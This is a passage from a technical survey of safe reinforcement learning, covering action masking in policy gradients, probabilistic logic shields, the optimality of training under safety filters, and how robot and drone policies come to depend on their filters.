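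In the robust safe gradient flow, the constraints $C_i(\theta) \le 0$ ensure that the controller is stable without the filter. They work like barrier functions for the parameters, because each update may use up at most a fraction γδ of the remaining margin. If δ is small enough, every update therefore leaves the controller stable, so the engineer can stop training at any time.

That part of the proof needs only smooth constraints, and the constraints are polynomials in the parameters. The convergence result also assumes that the gradient of the average cost is Lipschitz and that the error of the estimated gradient has a fixed bound. The filter has a kink where it begins to intervene, so the first assumption is not guaranteed. Averaging over starting points may round off the kinks, but the paper says only that the assumption holds when the parameters stay in a compact set. Even then, the cost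 can change steeply, because two runs that start close together behind an obstacle may go round it on opposite sides.

With several obstacles, the method merges the barriers into a soft minimum so that the filter keeps its closed formula. Without that formula, simulating ten seconds from 512 starting points at the paper's time step of 0.02 seconds would require solving 256,000 quadratic programs per update.

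The experiments use a point robot in the plane that controls its velocity directly:

- Inside a disc-shaped safe region, the filtered system at first had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable. After training none was visible, and all runs reached the target.
- Around one circular obstacle, training removed the stable resting point. The runs suggest that an unstable one remained, as the theory predicts.
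- Among five elliptical obstacles inside a box, there were three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training only unstable ones were left, and every sampled run reached the target.

The last experiment used κ = 5, so the soft minimum lowers the barrier's value by 0.14 midway between two ellipses. This is equivalent to making each ellipse about 7 per cent larger. The paper reports its results as plots of trajectories and does not compare the method with other training methods. The controller has only four gains, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work for a neural network policy.

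## Masking unsafe choices among discrete actions

A robot facing a pillar may have only four actions: left, right, straight on and brake. A safety layer can use an on-off rule to remove "straight on" completely, and the policy still gets a correct gradient because the rule changes the probabilities of the actions rather than the action the policy has picked.

### A mask inside the softmax

A policy network for discrete actions gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With a mask $m(s,a)$ that is 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones, the probabilities become

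$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, e^{z_b}} .$$

The division rescales the probabilities of the safe actions, so at least one action must stay available.

The mask can change abruptly from one state to another, but in any one state it is fixed, and $\pi'$ changes smoothly with the network's weights θ. The score-function gradient requires differentiating $\pi'$ only with respect to θ, not the state. As with the filters that Wang and colleagues studied, the mask must not depend on θ. Masking also avoids action aliasing, because each action the policy can pick is executed unchanged.

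Game-playing systems had used such masks for years as an implementation detail when Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the masked update is a valid policy gradient. In their example, four actions have equal scores, the third is masked, the policy picks the first, and the return is 1. Applied to the robot, the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the four scores are:

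| Probability used in the update | Left (chosen) | Right | Straight on (masked) | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Unmasked | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The first row is correct because the robot drew its action from the masked probabilities. The second row comes from applying the mask when choosing the action but not in the update, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking.

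### When the update ignores the mask

Suppose the three safe actions, left, right and brake, all earn a reward of 1. The correct updates average to zero over these actions. The naive updates average to (1/12, 1/12, −1/4, 1/12), so the policy keeps changing even though there is nothing to learn.

The error has a simple form. Let $P_{\text{safe}}$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to safe actions. For a safe action, $\pi(a) = \pi'(a)\, P_{\text{safe}}$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In any one state, the naive update is therefore on average

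$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Psi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s)\right] + \bar\Psi\; \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average of the return measure $\Psi$ over the actions taken in that state. The first term is the correct gradient and the second is the error.

If $\bar\Psi$ is positive, the error lowers the scores of unsafe actions, which does no harm while the mask is on. It also raises the score of each safe action in proportion to its current probability. An action with a probability of 0.8 after masking gets eight times the increase of an action with 0.1, regardless of their rewards, so the policy may converge too early on an action that is already likely. If $\bar\Psi$ is negative, the error makes the probabilities of the safe actions more even and raises the scores of the unsafe actions.

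A baseline equal to the average return makes $\bar\Psi$ zero and removes the error on average. This may be why naive masking often works tolerably well. But a learned critic only approximates that baseline, so some error remains.

The same mistake can occur with a shield that has the policy redraw until it proposes a safe action. The accepted actions follow exactly the masked probabilities. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, point out that learners behind such shields commonly use the unmasked log-probability, which can lead to a suboptimal policy even when the shield has perfect information.

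Also recording the rejected proposals would fix the update. In the example, the robot makes an average of 1/3 rejected proposals per decision, and these contribute (−1/12, −1/12, 1/4, −1/12). Adding this to the naive row of the table gives the correct update, (2/3, −1/3, 0, −1/3). Using proposed actions with unmasked probabilities is therefore valid, as it is for other layers inside the environment, but only if the learner counts every proposal.

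Q-learning needs the mask in its update too. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value of each action from the reward plus the highest value available in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues restrict that maximum to safe actions. Otherwise the learner's estimates would depend on the values of actions it can never take, and no experience would correct those values.

The same mismatch has recently appeared in language-model training. Many systems generate text by drawing only from the most likely next tokens. This truncation gives all other tokens probability zero, but some systems then compute the update from the full softmax. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) found that 7 of 55 training set-ups that disclosed their sampler did this without a correction. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. In single runs of 300 steps, a small model's entropy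 ended at 3.63 with the mismatch, 0.69 without truncation, and 0.54 with truncation in both sampling and the update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same two remedies, applying the same mask in the update or switching truncation off, and uses the second. The truncation in these systems came from software defaults, inherited settings and published recipes, according to the first paper's survey, and did not serve safety.

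### Harvesting in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, where the policy has to send a worker to harvest resources. The policy first selects a map square containing the unit it wants to command. Usually only two squares hold a suitable unit, so a random selection is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and 0.35 per cent on the largest. The mask removed invalid units and invalid attack targets but left some other invalid commands possible. Invalid commands break the game's rules and endanger nothing, but the mathematics of masking them is the same as for unsafe actions.

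They trained PPO for 500,000 steps with four random seeds per method. The second and third columns of the table give the share of training needed to reach an average return of 40, and the last two give returns. The penalty column shows the best of four settings, which ranged from no penalty to −1 for each invalid command.

| Map | Full mask: training needed | Naive mask: training needed | Penalty instead of mask: return | Mask removed after training: return |
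|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 9% | 12% | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 11% | 14% | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 11% | 31% | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 18% | 49% | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With the full mask, the policy reached a return of 40 on every map. Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the larger maps, the policy trained with penalties collected almost no reward and often learned only to avoid invalid commands.

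Naive masking slowed learning on the large maps but did not prevent it. Its final return was 38.5 on the largest map and 59.6 on the smallest, where the policy learned to cross the map and harvest additional resources. Each update also moved the policy much further than with the full mask, and Huang and Ontañón warn that this instability could cause problems on harder tasks. Their results support including the mask in the update, mainly for speed and stability.

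### What a masked policy does not learn

The correct update is zero for a masked action's score, so the policy learns nothing directly about that action. Training never directly penalizes the robot for driving into a pillar, and the score of "straight on" drifts as updates for other actions change the shared weights. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the policy selected an invalid unit in most of the 200 steps of a game on the three larger maps.

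Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why training without a mask can also go badly. Suppose a policy explores a dungeon where "descend" works only on a staircase. Before it finds one, every attempt to descend fails, and each failure lowers the score of "descend". Because the states share network weights, the score also falls on the staircase that the policy has not yet reached. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under a linear model, the probability of the action in that state is at most

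$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ adds up the suppression from all updates so far. The bound assumes that the unvisited state's features overlap with those of the visited states.

In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked policies eventually made up much of the difference. With the strongest of three network types, the final return averaged over four seeds was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one.

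When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from a policy trained with it, the policy's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The mask had made it unnecessary for the network to distinguish states where an action was valid from states where it was not, and its internal representations of the two were almost the same, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

Their remedy is to train the network to also predict which actions are valid, giving most weight to the predictions whose errors would change the policy most. After this training, the return was 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The predictions were 99 per cent accurate, which is good enough for a game, but a mask that is sometimes wrong cannot guarantee that a physical system stays safe. The method also needs the true mask during training.

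### Masking compared with replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three kinds of layer on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used ten random seeds for each of five learning algorithms, two of which choose from discrete actions. None of the layers allowed a safety violation. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest return on average, but the ranking differed between algorithms. The table shows the average returns of four of the algorithms on the quadrotor after training, without any penalty for interventions; higher is better.

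| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| DQN, discrete actions | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Masking came last with two of these algorithms and first with one. The gaps between masking and replacement are not much larger than the standard deviations for discrete masking, which were 0.14 with PPO and 0.16 with DQN. Discrete PPO without a safety layer reached a return of −0.11 and committed no violations after training. The layers therefore did not improve its final return, but only they guaranteed safety while it learned.

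In results not included in the table, a small penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. With this penalty, discrete PPO behind a replacement layer also reached −0.11. Krasowski and colleagues did not test a penalty with masking, because a masked policy never proposes an unsafe action.

They still recommend masking for discrete actions because it is easy to implement and performs well. Masking requires checking every action in every state, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, while replacement requires only checking the proposed action and having one safe action to substitute. If the procedure can verify only a few actions quickly, a masked policy has little to explore.

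The direct continuous counterpart of a mask cuts off the probability density outside the safe set and rescales the rest. For the robot in the aisle that proposes speeds around 1.4 metres per second, only 2.3 per cent of the bell curve lies in the safe range, so the layer would have to scale that part up about 44 times. The update would need the derivative of this scaling factor, which depends on an integral over the safe set that is hard to compute for complicated shapes in several dimensions. The box mask of Krasowski and colleagues and the ray mask of Stolz and colleagues avoid this integral by rescaling the actions themselves. Continuous masks, too, can serve purposes other than safety. In the four benchmarks of Stolz and colleagues, some permitted sets contain the safe actions and others contain the actions relevant to the task.

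### Shields that weigh the risk

A mask requires a yes-or-no verdict on every action, but a robot with noisy sensors may know only that an action is probably safe. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each action's probability by the estimated probability that it is safe:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\; \pi(b \mid s)} .$$

Adding the logarithm of each action's safety estimate to its score lets the action probabilities change smoothly with the estimates as well as with the policy's weights. If every estimate is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to the ordinary mask.

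Suppose the robot's four actions start out equally likely. The estimates are 1 for left and right, 0.2 for straight on and 0.8 for braking, which is below 1 because another vehicle is close behind. The shielded probabilities are then 0.33, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.27. If the policy picks left, the update is (0.67, −0.33, −0.07, −0.27), so straight on now has a small learning signal.

The drawback is that the robot can still drive into the pillar. The estimated risk of an unsafe action falls from 25 per cent to 11 per cent, whereas a mask that removed only "straight on" would reduce it to 7 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state, but only as measured by their model's estimates. Even if those estimates are accurate, a risk of 1 per cent per step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action over 100 independent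 steps. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the occasional unsafe action as useful because agents can learn from it, but this is acceptable only where a violation does no serious damage.

Yang and colleagues claim convergence to an optimal policy only when the safety information is perfect in every state. Their argument relies on the policy gradient theorem, which guarantees the correct gradient but not that a neural network following it reaches an optimal policy. When the safety information is uncertain, the policy can still learn to favor a risky action with a high reward. They therefore add a loss, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, which grows with the estimated risk of the shielded policy and accounts for every action, including those the policy did not execute. With perfect 0-or-1 estimates, this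 loss is always zero, so the policy still learns nothing from fully masked actions.

They compute the safety estimates by combining sensor readings with logical rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". They tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five seeds and 600,000 training steps. With noisy sensors, the method had 51 per cent fewer violations than plain PPO and 24.5 per cent fewer than a shield that rejects actions, and its return was slightly higher than theirs.

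In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors did not capture the car's inertia, so the shield allowed actions after which the car slid off the track. A sound mask would have to look ahead to account for inertia. The comparison also does not show how much the probabilities themselves contributed, because the rejecting shield used the mismatched update and had no safety loss. A hard mask with the correct update would have been a more informative baseline.

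Looking further ahead made the probabilistic shield safer but much slower. In the Pacman game, extending the look-ahead from one step to three reduced the normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.86. The time to evaluate the shield grew from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and reached 27 seconds with four steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that the rules for several steps can be cumbersome to specify exactly.

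## Treating the filter as part of the environment, and then removing it

With a score-function method such as PPO, the safety filter can be part of the environment, and its jumps then do not bias the gradient. The filter could still lower the return by limiting what the policy can do, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter leaves the best achievable safe return unchanged.

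### The optimality theorem

The theorem compares two problems. In the first, a policy must collect as much reward as possible and avoid failure states with probability 1. This is stricter than the usual form of constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the expected cost of violations and so permits rare failures. In the second, the policy is unconstrained, but a filter $\phi$ changes its actions before the system executes them.

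Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in $\Omega^*$. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, in every state of $\Omega^*$, it has two properties:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every proposal } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

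The first property makes the filter valid, because it never lets an unsafe action through, and the second makes it permissive, because it never changes a safe one. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the reward and the filter do not change over time.

Training is safe whatever the learning algorithm does. The state starts each episode in $\Omega^*$ and every executed action keeps it there, so by induction it never leaves.

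The second is that convergence guarantees carry over. The filtered system is an ordinary decision problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so any algorithm that provably converges on all such problems also converges on this one, as long as its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold.

The third conclusion concerns the return. The best value in the filtered system satisfies

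$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions. It cannot leave the safe set, and it reaches each safe action when the policy proposes that action. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\},$$

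which defines the best value for policies that are safe without a filter. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best values are equal. It follows that if a learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered system, running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe return.

The robot in the aisle can propose speeds from −2 to 2 metres per second, and the filter maps these to executed speeds from −1 to 1. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best permitted speed.

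The proof does not require the filter to be continuous, so it covers replacement as well as projection. It would still work if the second property required only that each safe action result from at least one proposal. The linear ray mask changes safe proposals but can still output every safe action, so its best return is the same too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only a further loss of reward caused by the filter. Safety itself can still reduce the reward. If the robot could get more reward by driving at 2 metres per second, it loses that extra reward under any method that keeps it safe.

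Real filters are often more cautious than a perfect one. Suppose the true speed limit along a 20-metre aisle is 1 metre per second, but the filter allows only 0.8 because its model overestimates the braking distance. The trip then takes 25 seconds instead of 20, and training cannot shorten it.

A learner may also fail to find the best policy. A gradient method with a neural network is usually guaranteed, at most, to reach a point where the gradient is zero. The policy that got stuck at the proposal (2, 0) behind a projection had reached such a point, although a better safe action was available.

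Two perfect filters with the same optimum can lead to different returns under exploration noise. For the earlier robot, whose reward is its executed speed, the best return without noise is 1 under both replacement and projection. When its proposals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the best average return is 0.63 under replacement, where unsafe proposals stop the robot. Under projection, the average is 0.998 if the mean proposal is 1.4, because the filter turns nearly every draw into exactly 1.

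The filter must also stay fixed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a more general decision process in which the executed action can depend on the whole policy, not only on the proposed action. If the filter changes with the policy, each policy update also changes the environment, and the convergence argument no longer applies.

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

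### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

The experiments testing the theory used a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the "goal" task, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the "circle" task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

A perfect filter is too hard to compute here, because the car has 40 or more sensor readings. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, along with a network that estimates how safe the car will remain. They built two filters from these:

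- The value-based filter checks the estimate and switches to the fallback if it is too low. Errors in the network can let unsafe actions through.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action only if the car reaches a near standstill without a violation. A stopped car can stay safe forever, so this filter is valid even if the fallback is imperfect.

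They trained the task policy with SAC behind each filter, using five random seeds. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task, and the value-based filter had fewer than both baselines. On the goal task, both filtered policies reached about the same return as plain SAC. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that high speed near the wall causes many crashes in this task, so a learner that avoids them spends more time on useful driving.

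These results show that a filter need not hinder learning, but not whether the policies reached the best safe return, which is unknown for these tasks. The comparison with CPO is also weak, because CPO's policy network had 64 neurons per layer and the SAC networks had 256. The count of zero violations covers only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps used to train the task policy, not the 2 million simulated steps that the fallback needed beforehand.

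### A task with a known optimum

Zhang and colleagues' method, FAITH, learns a filter and a task policy together. One of their tests provides a sharper check because the optimal controller can be calculated exactly. In this test, a point on a line accelerates by at most 1 and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward draws it towards 2 units from the centre, so the best safe behaviour is to approach the limit and brake just in time.

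| Controller | Return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

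With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts for a learner that converges well. The simplified filter ignores the limit on acceleration. Its cautious setting loses about 22 points of return, and its loose setting exceeds the optimal return only because every episode violates the limit. The result therefore holds only if the filter is both valid and permissive.

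FAITH builds its filter without a model of the system. A safety critic $Q_h$ learns the worst harm that will follow an action if the system then acts as safely as it can, with values above zero meaning a violation. The filter is a second network, trained to minimise

$$\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(Q_h(s,\tilde a) + \delta,\; 0\big).$$

The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal. The second penalises actions that the critic predicts to be unsafe, with a safety margin δ and a weight λ that grows during training. If no action is safe, exact projection has no solution, but the second term penalises every action, and a large λ makes the filter choose one with nearly the least predicted harm.

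The task policy's reward contains no safety term. Zhang and colleagues justify this by applying the theorem of Oh and colleagues directly to the filtered system. However, their learned filter stays fixed only during each policy update and keeps changing over the course of training. The changes seem to do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the return was −221.09 and the safety rate 99.98 per cent.

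Training through the filter made a bigger difference on the circle task from Safety Gymnasium. The return was 19.2 with it and 9.0 without it, averaged over three seeds, and the safety rate fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. The filter was present at deployment in both cases, so the difference shows how much a policy can gain from adapting to it.

### A learned filter on a humanoid

Zhang and colleagues then used FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping its whole body out of protected regions that represented nearby people. The researchers compared FAITH with an ordinary walking policy and with that same policy behind a simplified barrier filter, and tested each in 4,096 episodes.

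Without a filter, the robot was safe in 80.4 per cent of episodes, with a return of 2,428. FAITH raised the safety rate to 99.95 per cent, with a return of 2,365. At its most comparable setting, the barrier filter reached 99.71 per cent, with a return of 2,362. About 2 episodes failed with FAITH and 12 with the barrier filter. The policy used with the barrier filter had not been trained with that filter in place, so part of FAITH's advantage may come from training through the filter rather than from the learned filter itself.

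In a second task, the robot was pushed at the start. FAITH kept it out of the protected regions in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best barrier setting. That gap is too small to be clear evidence that FAITH is safer. Unlike with the barrier, when the robot could not stay upright safely under FAITH, it gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region. Its return was therefore lower, at 80 compared with about 115 for the barrier.

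Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes marking the protected region. It recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. They present this as a demonstration and give no safety statistics for the hardware.

They do not report how the task policy behaves without its filter, so these results don't show whether the policy has learned to avoid people or relies on the filter to do so.

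### Filtering while training on a drone

An earlier drone experiment in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this with a predictive filter. At each step, the filter searches for a 20-step plan that stays within the limits and ends in a region known to be safe. It chooses the plan that requires the smallest change to the policy's proposal, then executes that plan's first action.

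They combined the filter with a penalty for corrections and a rule that starts every training episode in a state where the filter can find such a plan. They used PPO to train a policy to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure of eight. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the figure, so following it exactly would break them. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
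|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policy with a correction weight of 1 did best with the filter and lost 85 per cent of its return when the filter was removed. A weight of 10 prevented this loss on average, but the return with the filter on was about 3 points lower. The return does not include violations, so a policy can keep its return without the filter and still be unsafe. Every policy broke the limits once its filter was removed, including those with high weights.

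The policies trained without a filter received more reward when they also flew without one, because they could then follow the figure beyond the limits. With the filter added, the first policy's reward fell to 200.2 and it often chattered at the limit. Its motor commands changed more than twice as fast as those of the policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1.

Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the training steps that standard training needed. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, had warned that safe methods often look better in such comparisons because only they start from easy states, while the unprotected learner must also learn to recover from hopeless ones. When they corrected such differences in earlier studies,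 almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Some of the drone's faster learning probably comes from its starting states, since Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that safe starting states alone sped up learning considerably.

In this simulation, each training step also took about five times as long with the filter. In the more detailed simulator used for the real drone, the simulation took most of the time, and the filter added only about 14 per cent.

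For the hardware test, they trained policies in that simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie, always with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375. The policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 reached 316.1, 20 per cent more than the 263.5 from standard training without a penalty. But standard training with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so the gain over the better baseline was only 1.4 per cent. That baseline also flew more smoothly than the filtered policy with the highest return. Most of the benefit on the real drone therefore seems to come from teaching the policy about the limits, whether through a filter or a penalty.

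The filter was not strictly valid in either experiment. To avoid states where its optimisation problem had no solution, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed but penalised small violations, which explains the remaining 0.22 per cent in the simulation. For the real drone, they also planned for a model error of the average plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they had measured was more than twice that.

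### Training with a filter, a safety reward, both or neither

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effect of the filter from that of a safety reward. A simulated robot must cross a square area to a goal without touching obstacles or walls, whose positions change between episodes. The filter is a barrier function for the nearest obstacle or wall. The learner is PPO, so the filter's jumps do not bias the gradient.

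The safety reward has two parts. With $h$ as the barrier function, $a$ as the proposed velocity and $\tilde a$ as the filtered one, it is

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min\big(\nabla h^\top a + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + e^{-\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1 .$$

The first part is negative if the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The second ranges from 0 for an unchanged proposal to −1 for a large correction. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a pillar and proposes to drive straight at it at 1 metre per second, with α = 1 per second. The filter halves the speed. With σ = 0.5, the first part is −0.5 and the second −0.63. The training multiplies their sum by 100, so this proposal receives a penalty of 113, while the reward for progress towards the goal is at most 20 per step. Training therefore strongly discourages proposals that the filter would correct.

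Yang, Werner and colleagues trained four variants for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments and tested each variant in over 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
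| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter was almost perfect as long as the filter stayed on. Without it, the policy did worse than one trained without any protection. The unprotected policy had experienced collisions during training, while the filtered one could head straight for an obstacle and the filter would correct its course.

The safety reward made practically no difference in tests with the filter on, where the gap between 99.0 and 98.8 per cent success is within chance for this number of tests. It accounted for most of the improvement in tests with the filter off. Training with the filter as well as the safety reward raised success there only from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, which is also within chance. Training with the filter may help more under disturbances. When the robot's velocity included random errors, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7 per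 cent of tests without a filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the safety reward alone. However, the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so this gap could reflect one lucky run.

Although these figures do not show it, the filter also prevented violations during training, and both filtered variants learned faster than the unfiltered ones.

### Stairs and obstacles without a filter

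Yang, Werner and colleagues also trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 in simulation with both the filter and the safety reward, then ran them on the real robot without a filter. They argue that humanoids have little spare computing power and that noisy position estimates make filters on them unreliable.

In one trial, the robot received velocity commands that would have driven it into obstacles. It located the obstacles with a camera and changed its speed to avoid them. It then climbed stairs 14 centimetres high without seeing them, relying on its sense of its own joints and movement. During training, the barrier function for this task had kept the swinging foot away from the next stair's edge.

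On stairs 30 centimetres high, the policy trained with both components climbed up and down, while a policy trained without them caught its foot and stumbled. The robot also climbed rough concrete stairs outdoors. These trials show that what a policy learns while training with a filter can transfer to a real robot. But the paper reports no failure rates for them, and it compares the full method only with a policy that had neither component, so they do not show which component helped.

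### Why an optimal policy can be unsafe

These results are consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees the return only of the policy and filter together. Suppose the robot in the aisle earns most by driving at 1 metre per second, and projection limits it to that speed. The robot then drives at 1 metre per second whether the policy proposes 1 or 2, so both policies are optimal with the filter. If the filter is removed, the policy that proposes 2 drives the robot into the wall.

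If the policy explores with noise, training even favours the unsafe proposal. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean proposal of 1 gives an average executed speed of 0.92, because about half the draws fall below the limit. A mean of 1.4 gives 0.998, because the filter lowers nearly all the draws to the limit. The policy therefore gets more reward by proposing speeds above the limit.

A penalty for corrections pulls the proposal back, but only if it is large enough. The next table shows the best mean proposal for this robot when the learner subtracts $w(a-\tilde a)^2$ from the reward:

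| Weight $w$ | Best mean proposal | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | as far above 1 as possible | almost 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

At a weight of 1, the policy's mean proposal is still beyond the limit. At a weight of 10, the mean proposal is safe, but 29 per cent of the policy's noisy draws are unsafe. Similarly, the drone's policy depended heavily on the filter at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it kept its return when the filter was removed.

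### When dependence forms

Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence on the filter in 880 trained policies. They call a policy dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter. They tested PPO and SAC on balancing a pendulum and on docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions, with four kinds of filter and ten random seeds for each combination.

The table gives the success rates of PPO behind a filter. The filter switches to a backup controller when a simulation shows that, without switching now, the backup could no longer keep the system safe.

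| Task | Penalty for interventions | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| | yes | 89% | 92% |

Policies did not become dependent on the filter in the pendulum task, where the reward already favours staying upright and therefore safe. In two-dimensional docking, they became dependent on it whether or not they were trained with the penalty. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty did not depend on the filter, while those trained without the penalty did poorly with or without the filter.

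The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 per intervention, so even a full episode of 1,000 interventions incurred a total penalty of just 1, equal to the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty for later work, but the drone experiment suggests that a larger penalty might have prevented more of the dependence on the filter.

With the same set-up, some seeds produced policies that depended on the filter and others did not. An engineer cannot tell from the training method alone whether a policy needs its filter, and so has to test the policy with the filter off, preferably in simulation. PPO policies became dependent more often than SAC policies. Filters that switched to a backup at the last moment left more room to explore than filters that made the smallest possible correction at every step. Of the four kinds of filter, a switch based on a safe region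 computed in advance produced the best policies for use without a filter.

### Keeping the filter or relying on the policy

The argument for keeping the filter permanently is that it provides a safety guarantee. Even the best policy from *CBF-RL* failed in 7.3 per cent of tests without its filter and in 1 per cent with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with a correction penalty, because doing so removes the guarantee and may reduce performance. *Learning When to Act* draws a similar conclusion from its test without the override and its penalty, in which a measure of position error doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the quadrotor.

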